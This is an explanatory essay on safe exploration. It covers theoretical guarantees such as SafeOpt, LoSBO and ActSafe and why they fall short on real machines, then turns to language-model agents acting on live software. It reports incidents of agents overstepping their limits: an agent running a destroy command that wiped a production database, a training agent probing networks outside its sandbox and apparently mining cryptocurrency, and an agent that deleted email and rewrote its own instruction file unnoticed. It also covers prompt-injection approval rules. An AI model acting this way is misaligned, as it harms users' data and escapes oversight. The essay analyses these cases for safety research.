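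Cappelen and colleagues argue against optimists who deny that failure is certain. They say that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, whose reliability has a ceiling, and that doing harm is easy while preventing it takes precision. Even if safety measures usually keep ahead of the danger, they may briefly fall behind. A ceiling on reliability does make failure certain eventually, but it may take a long time. If the risk stayed at a floor of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without failure would be about 90%. And if the risk kept falling fast enough, as in the earlier example where it shrank with the square of time, the total risk would stay small for ever.

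Another reply is to count all the failures instead of only the first. In Cappelen and colleagues' own example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They answer that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. With these numbers, sacrificing the village would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than about 7 percentage points. People would have to learn from the smaller disaster, and elsewhere in the paper Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough.

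The climbing example also depends on the fall ending the climb. If she falls from four feet, she is back on the ground. An early AI failure might instead leave the technology as powerful as before, and companies might keep developing it, in which case the small failure would not have prevented the large one. Cappelen and colleagues say their reasoning also applies to each new climb, but this works only if each one starts from the ground.

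A third reply is to limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with very powerful AI, and they note that such measures may also delay failures. But they accept that some measures make a failure both less likely and less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, might be a very good idea because they would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab if she fell.

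A cap on an exploring robot's speed makes collisions less likely and less harmful, so the argument that some dangers can be discovered only through disaster gives no reason to remove it. A system that corrects the robot's mistakes without reporting them may only delay an accident until it does more harm. If the owner sees a clean record and moves the robot from an empty warehouse to a crowded street, the first mistake that the system misses will be more harmful there. The remedy is to keep correcting the mistakes but record every one, as airlines do with near misses, so that the owner can see how often the robot would have failed.

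## Whether the guarantees hold on real machines

A mathematical guarantee about safe sets can rest on assumed values for numbers such as L, the limit on how fast safety can change. On a real machine, someone has to find those values without running the dangerous experiments that would reveal them.

### A number that nobody can look up

Besides L, SafeOpt and many of its successors need a number B that limits how complicated the unknown safety function can be. Mathematicians measure this with the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a collection of functions defined by the chosen kernel. The norm is larger for functions that vary more or oscillate faster, and B has to be at least as large as the norm. It directly affects the width of the agent's confidence intervals. In the version that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends, their half-width is b standard deviations,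 where

b = B + (R/√λ)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

R is a limit on the measurement noise, λ is the model's assumed noise variance, and K is a table of the model's assumed similarities between the measured options. If the function's norm is 10, b must be more than 10.

In the paper, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the ways of expressing the norm and found none that gives a usable value for B in practice. Measurements give only lower limits, because the function may vary sharply between the measured points. The theory also relates the norm to how much of the function consists of rapid oscillations. This helps mathematicians' intuition, but even an engineer who knows a machine well can't turn that knowledge into a value for B. Designers can't find the value by trial and error either, because the machine has to be safe from the first experiment.

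Data from safe operation can be especially misleading. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from balance by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999, less than 0.005% of the original distance is left after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, the distance grows 22,000-fold over the same number of steps. Someone who had tried only values below 1 would have seen a well-behaved function and no sign that the system becomes unstable just above 1.

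Programmers have therefore guessed the value of b. Every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants known to Fiedler and colleagues replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They tested a value of 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each function. For 27% of the sets on average, the true function fell outside the confidence interval at one or more points.

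An interval can be wrong in a place the agent never visits, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table shows the results for several settings and for LoSBO, their proposed replacement. The last column compares the best option the agent found with the best one overall, measuring both from the safety limit.

| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Value of the option found |
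|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of b = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| B = 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| B = 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with the guessed constant chose something unsafe. So did 1,338 of the runs with B too low, where the designers had asked for a risk of at most 1%. With the correct B there was no violation in a million runs, so the theorem is sound and rather cautious. But nearly a third of those runs never got started, and with B doubled, more than two thirds didn't. A designer who doesn't know the norm can't tell which of these cases applies to their machine. Even with a correct B, Fiedler and colleagues got violations when they set the kernel's length scale, which controls how far apart two options can be and still count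 as similar, to four times its true value.

### Doing without the number, or estimating it

LoSBO leaves B out of the safety rule. After taking a reading y at option x′, the agent adds to its safe set every option x for which

y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ ξ,

where E is the largest possible measurement error, d is distance and ξ is the safety limit. The robot on a line in the earlier worked example used the same arithmetic. If E and L are right, LoSBO never makes an unsafe choice, so the guarantee doesn't even need a δ. The statistical model now only suggests where to measure next. Designers can adjust it as they like, and a bad model wastes time but causes no harm.

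Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers are much more likely to know L than B, because L is a limit on a slope and relates to how sensitive a machine is to its settings. This seems right, but their experiments didn't test it. They calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. They also reject estimating L from data during learning, since the agent would need to know L to collect the data safely. Safety also depends on the error limit, E. LoSBO never removes an option from its safe set, so with L = 0.5, one reading that is too high by E + 1 can permanently add 2 metres of uncertified ground. The proof covers only safety, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though they never found one.

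Tokmak and colleagues keep B and estimate it as the agent learns. Before each experiment, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and takes a value near the top of the list. With their settings it may discard roughly the highest 8%. As an extra precaution, a neural network also estimates the norm, which can only raise the result. In a test on 200 artificial functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two.

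On six simulated control tasks, the method improved the starting policy each time without a violation. SafeOpt often broke the limit when its guess for B was low, for example by crashing a lunar lander, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned the controller of a real pendulum, which a motor keeps upright by swinging an arm beneath it. The controller was much better after 30 experiments, all safe.

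The resulting guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. At the settings Tokmak and colleagues used, B is high enough with probability 0.9 and the intervals are right with probability 0.99, so a run is free of violations with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This bound itself holds with 99% confidence, because the artificial functions may be an unlucky sample. The guarantee also depends on a new assumption, that the real function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the artificial functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this "implies a sampling oracle", a way of drawing functions from whatever process produced the real machine. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier version of the idea, assumed instead that the artificial functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the real function's.

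So the data help, but they can't restore the original guarantee without a prior, which is a belief about what machines are typically like. The prior is least trustworthy for a machine with an unusual, abrupt danger, which is when the owner needs the guarantee most.

### From the proof to the program

SafeOpt tunes a handful of settings, whereas four more recent methods, from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, choose a machine's actions step by step while learning a model of how it moves. All four proofs assume a bound B on the norm of the machine's dynamics, so all four methods have the problem that Fiedler and colleagues described.

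*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. Before each episode, the agent keeps only policies whose expected cost is within the budget under every model of the machine that the data still allow. It first chooses those that will visit places where its model is uncertain, and later tries to earn reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and the agent ends with nearly the best policy it can safely reach. The proof's limit on the number of exploration episodes is very loose and grows at least with the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the limit by 64 or more.

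The algorithm in the proof is difficult to run when states and actions are continuous, so the researchers approximated it. They used Gaussian processes for two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, and the agent incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with its best estimate and ignored uncertainty did incur safety costs. For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, they used an ensemble, a small group of neural networks trained on the same data, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. No theorem guarantees that the real machine behaves like any of these networks.

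An untrained network also can't predict which actions are dangerous. Every agent in the image tests therefore began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps, collecting data with no penalty for violations. This equals 200 episodes of the length Ray and colleagues used in the same set of tasks. Afterward, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three earlier methods over ten repetitions, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data and did no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot those steps might be the most dangerous, and the researchers imagine them being supervised.

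ActSafe needs somebody to return the machine to a starting position after each episode. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, drop this requirement. Their guarantee is also stricter, because it covers every step of one continuous run rather than the average cost of an episode. The agent must start in a region where a known controller can keep it forever, whichever of the possible models is true, and it must be able to get from any point in that region to any other within a limited time.

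The agent then carries out only plans that stay within the limits and return to the region under every possible model. Among these, it looks for one that passes through a place it knows little about under at least one model. The agent learns either from visiting that place or from how the machine's actual path differs from the predicted one. An improved version of the algorithm makes a new plan as soon as it has useful data, so the agent seldom has to go back to the region, although it always has a way to do so.

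Small errors are the main obstacle, because they grow as the machine moves. Suppose that two nearby states can move apart by a factor of at most L at each step, and that the model and the noise together cause an error of at most e per step. After H steps the machine can be as far from its predicted position as

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

For e = 1 mm and H = 20, this is 57 mm if L is 1.1 and more than 6 metres if L is 1.5. A plan that has to be safe under every model must leave room for such errors, so when L is 1.5 the agent may find no plan that takes it anywhere new. More data reduces the error that comes from the model but not the error that comes from noise.

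No computer can check every possible model, so the program checks a finite sample of them and considers only simple policies. Prajapat and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds with these limits. They applied the method to car racing and to a drone affected by aerodynamic forces, and report that it quickly approached the best policy without compromising safety.

The third method, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy until the episode ends. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, an agent with a budget of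 25 that has already used 10 may take an action whose estimate is 12 but not one whose estimate is 16.

Between episodes, the agent practises inside its own model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent gets only the reward that policy could be relied on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that would trigger a handover, if it can earn more that way. The theorem again limits expected cost in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the cautious policy is safe on the real machine and the model's uncertainty is accurate. The implementation uses a neural ensemble to estimate the uncertainty, and the agent also has to learn the cost function.

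Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in simulators with altered dynamics, then let the agent continue learning under the correct dynamics. The agent stayed within the budget in all five repetitions of each of five tasks, and did at least as well as any of three rival methods that also stayed within it. They then used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the agent ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

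The fourth method, by Vignola and colleagues, requires a policy to meet the budget, with a small margin, under every one of M randomly drawn models. If at least one of them is close enough to the real machine, the policy is safe there too. To make this happen with probability at least 1 − δ, the proof requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ))),

where d is the number of values that describe the machine's state, and φ is a positive number that grows as the designers demand a closer match. Even if φ were zero, a machine with d = 2 and B = 3 would need about 24,000 models for δ = 0.05. With B = 10 it would need about 8 × 10⁴³. Vignola and colleagues call this a conservative worst-case limit and found that far fewer models were enough. They used 30 in their tests with Gaussian processes and five in their neural ensembles.

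The tests with Gaussian processes (GPs) depart from the theorem in other ways. The program discourages violations with a fixed penalty instead of forbidding them as the theorem does. In the main tests, it also draws a new random prediction at each step, which the theory doesn't cover, instead of following one model throughout. The agent still met its constraint in every episode of two simulated tasks, across all five repetitions. Drawing the models in a way closer to the proof led to small violations on one task. Vignola and colleagues write that the neural network version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

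They ran that version on the same kind of race car. A safe but mediocre policy drove it for 25,000 steps (about seven minutes at 60 steps a second) to give the networks real data. The agent then learned for 75 episodes, and they repeated this three times. The agent improved on the starting policy and stayed within its budget.

### What a run without violations shows

On the race car, Vignola and colleagues also ran a version that started from the same data but enforced the budget only on the average of the networks' estimates. This version had higher collision costs during training. Requiring a policy to be safe by every network's estimate therefore seems to help on a real machine, as it did in simulation.

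The method's absolute level of safety is much less clear. Three repetitions of 75 episodes make 225 episodes, but these aren't independent trials, because each policy builds on the one before. The 3/n rule, which would put the risk below about 1.3% per episode after 225 independent trials without a violation, therefore doesn't apply. A guarantee about the whole of learning applies to complete learning runs, and the researchers have very few of those. For records with no violations, the table gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a violation per learning run.

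| Test on a real machine | Learning runs | Violation risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Tokmak and colleagues) | 1 | 95% |
| Race car (Vignola and colleagues) | 3 | 63% |
| Race car (Wendl and colleagues) | 5 | 45% |

It would take 59 clean learning runs to show by experiment alone that the risk is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Researchers could do fewer runs if they could rely on the proofs, but the proofs don't cover the programs that drove the car. The theorem and the clean runs support each other only loosely. The theorem makes it plausible that the idea works, and the runs show that an approximation of it can work on one machine.

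In Vignola and colleagues' test, a car can hit a tyre and still count as safe, or "clean". The cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses in collisions, and they set the budget at 15 to allow minor contact with the tyres. This rule is sensible for a small car and a tyre, but it would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a child.

Because the possible harm was so small, a few runs were enough to justify continuing the research. Fiedler and colleagues point out that where a crash only spoils an experiment, a method that tolerates some crashes may be the better choice, since it can explore more boldly. But a good record with a cheap car is weak support for using the same program on an expensive or dangerous machine, where a crash could do much more harm.

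The operator's ability to intervene also matters. Vignola and colleagues' method in effect requires someone to return the car to the start after each episode, so a bad episode can't lead to a worse one. But a person could hardly prevent a collision, because the car receives six commands in the 0.1 seconds that Saunders and colleagues estimate people need to judge what they see. An operator can stop the experiment after the first crash, which helps if that crash is harmless but not if it is fatal.

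Outside robotics, researchers have used SafeOpt-type methods to tune a particle accelerator and to adjust deep brain stimulation, which treats patients with electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey, also lists related work on a high-pressure fuel supply system. *ActSafe* describes such methods as needing remarkably little data and being safe during learning on real systems, but limited to policies with few parameters. If Fiedler and colleagues are right that all the implementations used rules of thumb, the theorem didn't guarantee this safety, which came instead from sensible guesses, having only a few settings to adjust, and whatever other protection the machines had.

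How well that other protection works depends on the machine. A data centre usually warms up gradually, so an ordinary controller has time to take over from a learning agent that cools it badly. If a particle accelerator's operators can cut the beam before a poor setting damages anything, they lose only time. Patients receiving brain stimulation are harder to protect. A doctor can restore the old settings within moments, but somebody first has to notice that the new ones are doing harm, and a change in mood or judgement may take longer to show than a tremor.

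A fallback adds the most safety when it still works if the agent's model is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designers' assumptions are wrong in a way that leads to a dangerous action, and a separate safeguard stops 99% of such actions. The risk is then 0.1%. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, however, the cautious policy takes over only when the agent's own estimate of future cost is high enough. If the networks all underestimate a danger, the handover comes too late. The two failures are therefore not independent, and the risk may be close to the full 10%. A cap on current built into a stimulator, or a mechanical stop on a robot's arm, works regardless of the agent's estimates. It requires no estimate of B, but someone has to know beforehand how much current or movement is too much.

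## Language-model agents that explore live software

A language-model agent is a language model that a program connects to tools, so that it can edit files, run commands, use accounts and send requests over a network. Developers train many of these agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the agents then work on systems that their users depend on. Physical safeguards, such as stopping a robot's arm or limiting its current, don't apply to these agents, but they can still do harm by deleting the only copy of some data or publishing a secret.

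Most of the agents in earlier sections explored by a rule a programmer wrote, such as making a random move one time in ten, whereas a language-model agent explores mainly by judgement it learned in training. If someone asks it to repair a broken program, it may list the files, read the error log and run a test, because such steps have tended to help. It still picks its words partly at random, but from options that training has made likely. An engineer can reduce this randomness, but the agent then takes its most likely action more often, whether or not that action is safe.

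Safe-set methods are also hard to apply, because they need a measure of distance between situations and a limit on how fast safety can change over that distance. Distance on the ground can be measured in metres, but commands and files have no obvious equivalent. One stray space in a delete command can change its target from a single folder to a whole disk. A command that was harmless one day can also be ruinous the next if a file elsewhere on the machine has changed.

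Learned judgement can also lead to too little exploration. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse than simple explore-and-exploit programs on every task. When they had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, they often settled on a minor peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts close to it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two helpers, one better than the other. They usually committed to one within a few rounds, often the worse one, and never reconsidered. The first study's close analysis covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and stronger ones may do better. But early commitment is a safety problem in software, because looking first is usually easy and acting on a wrong guess may do harm.

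### What the agent explores for

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that learned exploration changes how engineers can check an agent's safety. Under the ε-greedy rule, the random moves are separate from the policy. If the policy is safe without them, an engineer only has to check that random moves are safe on average in that environment. A learned explorer uses a single policy both to explore and to perform its task, so the engineer can't check the two separately.

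Shah replied that there are two kinds of exploration. Across training runs, an algorithm written by people makes the agent vary its behaviour so that training can discover what works. Within a run, the policy itself gathers information it needs for the task. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a program that plays the game Dota 2. Its developers varied the game during training, and it learned to find out how strong a certain monster was in the current match. A coding agent explores in both ways. It makes many different attempts at a task in training, and it looks around an unfamiliar project when somebody uses it.

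In 2020 Hubinger accepted this distinction but criticised the usual definition of safe exploration, which Shah had summarised as the agent not making a mistake even by accident. If an accident is any failure the engineers didn't intend, the definition covers most of AI safety, but if it is a result the model didn't intend, avoiding accidents is just part of being competent. Hubinger preferred to define the problem as improving exploration across training runs, mainly so that exploration interferes less with the task. Shah answered that he had only described how the field used the term, and agreed that the definition made little sense for powerful AI. He still found it useful for present systems, such as a self-driving car that has to train without a single collision, because engineers can use what they know to guide the training.

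Hubinger also worried that a model has reason to seek information that helps it pursue the goal it has learned, but not information that would correct that goal. Suppose its designers want it to reach the end of a maze, but it has learned to look for the green arrow that marked the end in training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it may explore skilfully and find the arrow, but it won't try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which one the designers meant. Shah pointed out that a model with the right uncertainty about its objective would explore that question too. Hubinger agreed, but said it was unclear how to build such a model or verify that one had been built.

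If Shah is right about present systems, whether an agent can explore safely depends largely on what its engineers know and can build into training. Hubinger's argument implies that preventing accidents isn't enough, since an agent could make no mistakes by its own standards and still do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Withholding a permission helps against both accidents and wrong goals, because it blocks an action whatever the reason for it. A safeguard that relies on the agent's own caution may fail when the agent has the wrong goal.

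One of the researchers behind Safety Gym predicted that the boundaries between runs would eventually disappear, since people learn without them. Part of that boundary is already gone for an agent that carries its memory from one job to the next, because what it tries on a live system in one job can affect how it behaves in later ones.

### Three incidents

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using an agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service in February 2026. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a file recording what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the site as empty and began to build everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

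Grigorev then copied the old records across so that the agent could compare them. The agent replaced the current file with the old one. It then wrote that it would run Terraform's destroy command, which would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the old file described his live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

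The agent ran the command because it was wrongly confident about the result, not because it was exploring. Checking first would have helped, since Terraform can list what a destroy command would delete. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands and for relying on backups he hadn't tested.

A case from training comes closer to exploration. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the language-model agent ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers early one morning. The alerts included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and its actions went beyond the sandbox meant to contain it. Probing an unfamiliar network is at least a way to learn about it. Mining is harder to explain as a way to learn to write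 software, and it better fits Hubinger's worry about goals, but network traffic can't show what the model was pursuing.

For the third case, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own accounts. A user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the earlier text and dropped this instruction, and the agent started deleting the user's email. The user couldn't stop it remotely. The agent had lost an instruction and was not experimenting, so a more careful exploration algorithm would not have restored the instruction. A mail account that required separate confirmation for deletions would have prevented the loss.

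Some losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware reports in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. Losses can also happen too fast for anyone to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is nearly 50 files in the tenth of a second that Saunders and colleagues give a person to judge one frame of a game, so a supervisor has to stop the command before it starts.

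### Backups, test copies and permissions

Engineers have practical substitutes for the resets, simulators, safe sets and mentors of the theory.

| Precaution | Counterpart in the theory | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Save the files or database before the agent acts | Resetting after a run | Sent messages, leaked data, payments and other effects outside the copy |
| Let the agent work on a test copy | A simulator | Dangers that exist only in the live system |
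| Give the agent few permissions | A safe set | Misuse of the permissions that the job requires |
| Ask a person before irreversible steps | A mentor who blocks actions | Steps that the person approves by mistake |

A language-model agent is easier to reset than a robot in one respect, because an operator can always undo what it has read and concluded by cutting the latest text from its context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates this from what the agent has changed outside its context, which an operator can undo only partly. Cutting the text may also remove the agent's knowledge of its mistake, so it could make the same one again.

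*L3M* (2026) applies a similar distinction in a program for running agents. The program saves a file's contents before the agent changes it, so the change can be undone. It can't undo web requests or code pushes to a shared server, so it allows them only to addresses the agent has permission to contact.

To see how common irreversible actions are, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, a common connection standard.

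| What happens if the call succeeds | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside changes | 333 | 62.1% |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | 5.8% |
| A further action can make up for it at a known cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| Recovery needs a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| Nobody can reverse it | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools are harmless and only let an agent look around, but 115 of the 203 that change something (57%) can do something irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted these provisional labels with AI help, and the labels describe what tools can do, not how often agents do it. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75, rated 67 tools as harder to undo and rated six as easier. Irreversible tools may therefore make up more than 21.5% of all the tools.

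One system treats any tool it has no information about as irreversible and asks for approval before using it. The approved tools work like a safe set, except that a person certifies each one, so the agent can't extend the set by taking measurements nearby.

The drawback of requiring approval is the large number of questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied three approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the points where each rule would have stopped the agent. In 1,209 of the runs, the agent was doing ordinary work. In others, someone had planted malicious instructions, and in 29 of those the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible.

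| When the rule asks for approval | Questions in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also before possible leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule adds only nine questions and catches 11 more attacks, all of them because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent that has seen private data can give it away in the web address it requests, so even exploring by reading, which seems safest, carries a risk. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question under this rule. The replay can't show whether people would have answered well, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

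Undoing an agent's changes can erase other people's work. In all eight tests where a second person edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's edits. In a database test, deleting the table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

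Few agent systems have a way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer. A backup is useful only if the agent can't destroy it and someone has tested it. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, restores one automatically every night to check that it works, and runs every command himself. These changes make another such loss much less likely, though he no longer lets the agent act on its own.

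### What the agent knows before it starts

The case for trusting such agents is that they start with some knowledge of what can go wrong. An agent that begins with random moves has to learn which actions are harmful by trying them, while a language model's training text includes accounts of lost databases. Grigorev's agent, for example, advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had followed the advice, the command would probably not have reached the database.

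Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of 12 language models on 144 tasks. Another model simulated the tools, so the agents' actions had no real consequences. Adding a paragraph that told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences, or didn't know enough to judge them, raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. The models had evidently learned something about risk that they didn't use without prompting.

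Plaut acknowledges that a paragraph about safety that didn't mention quitting might have worked just as well. The test also used one set of tasks, and a language model scored the results. Still, the test suggests that an agent with broad knowledge can recognise many dangers without causing them first.

The proofs about asking for help require an agent to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is different from recognising danger. Plaut and collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which a conventional agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran to the wall. As in Hubinger's maze, the agent was skilful but had the wrong goal. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor when it seemed unsure. Several elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing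 at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help.

Language models may give better signals. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that chat models gave inaccurate probabilities for their answers. Correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities, especially in more capable models. But a question with four possible answers is much simpler than a live server, and an agent can be confident and wrong, as Grigorev's was.

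Broad knowledge also leaves out local facts. That agent could not have learned from its training text which file on Grigorev's computer described the live platform. It had to check, and a model that commits early may not check. Even very good recognition leaves some risk when agents do a lot of work. If a company's agents consider 1,000 destructive commands in a year and recognise 99% of them, they still run about ten. Prior knowledge can make the first attempt far safer than a random one, but it gives no bound δ on the chance of a violation.

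Plaut therefore wants agents that notice when they are uncertain, ask for help, and do nothing risky until they get it. Plaut grants that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty, and presents the approach as a way to train agents, not to catch bad ones. The aim is to train an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. This is close to what Shah suggested to Hubinger, whose question of how anyone could verify it remains open.

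### Agents that never stop looking for something new

Sheth and colleagues are concerned with open-ended agents, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal. In their position paper, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, they argue that safety has to come before deployment. They define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what the system will produce. Let Mₜ be what the observer has learned by time t, A an output, and ℒ the size of the observer's error in predicting it. The system is novel if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* with

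E[ℒ(Mₜ, A at t′)] < E[ℒ(Mₜ, A at t*)].

An observer who stops learning will always encounter later outputs that are harder to predict than earlier ones. A safety test has the same weakness, because the observer may correctly judge that today's outputs are below some limit on expected harm, but later ones may exceed it. Sheth and colleagues mention an OpenClaw agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to the file that guides its behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

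An unpredictable output can be as harmless as Shah's unfamiliar food, so the definition doesn't show that new outputs are dangerous. It also requires that an observer who has watched for longer predicts better, so an overseer who keeps learning may keep up if the agent isn't too fast. Sheth and colleagues recommend such overseers, along with limits on how much an agent may change from one output to the next.

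They also describe a triangle of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their evidence is that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry. This shows that growth can outpace security, but not that it must. An agent that proposes thousands of mathematical proofs, with a program to check each one, can be fast and inventive without endangering anyone. The trade-off is much more plausible when the only way to find out what an output does is to use it on a live system.

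For high-stakes uses, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance ε of behaviour already known to be safe, and cite SafeOpt as a model. This again raises the problem of measuring distance between commands. They propose using a language model to judge how new and how risky an action is. Such a judge could catch many mistakes, but it is also a learned system, and if it had the same gaps in knowledge as the agent, it would tend to approve the agent's bad commands.
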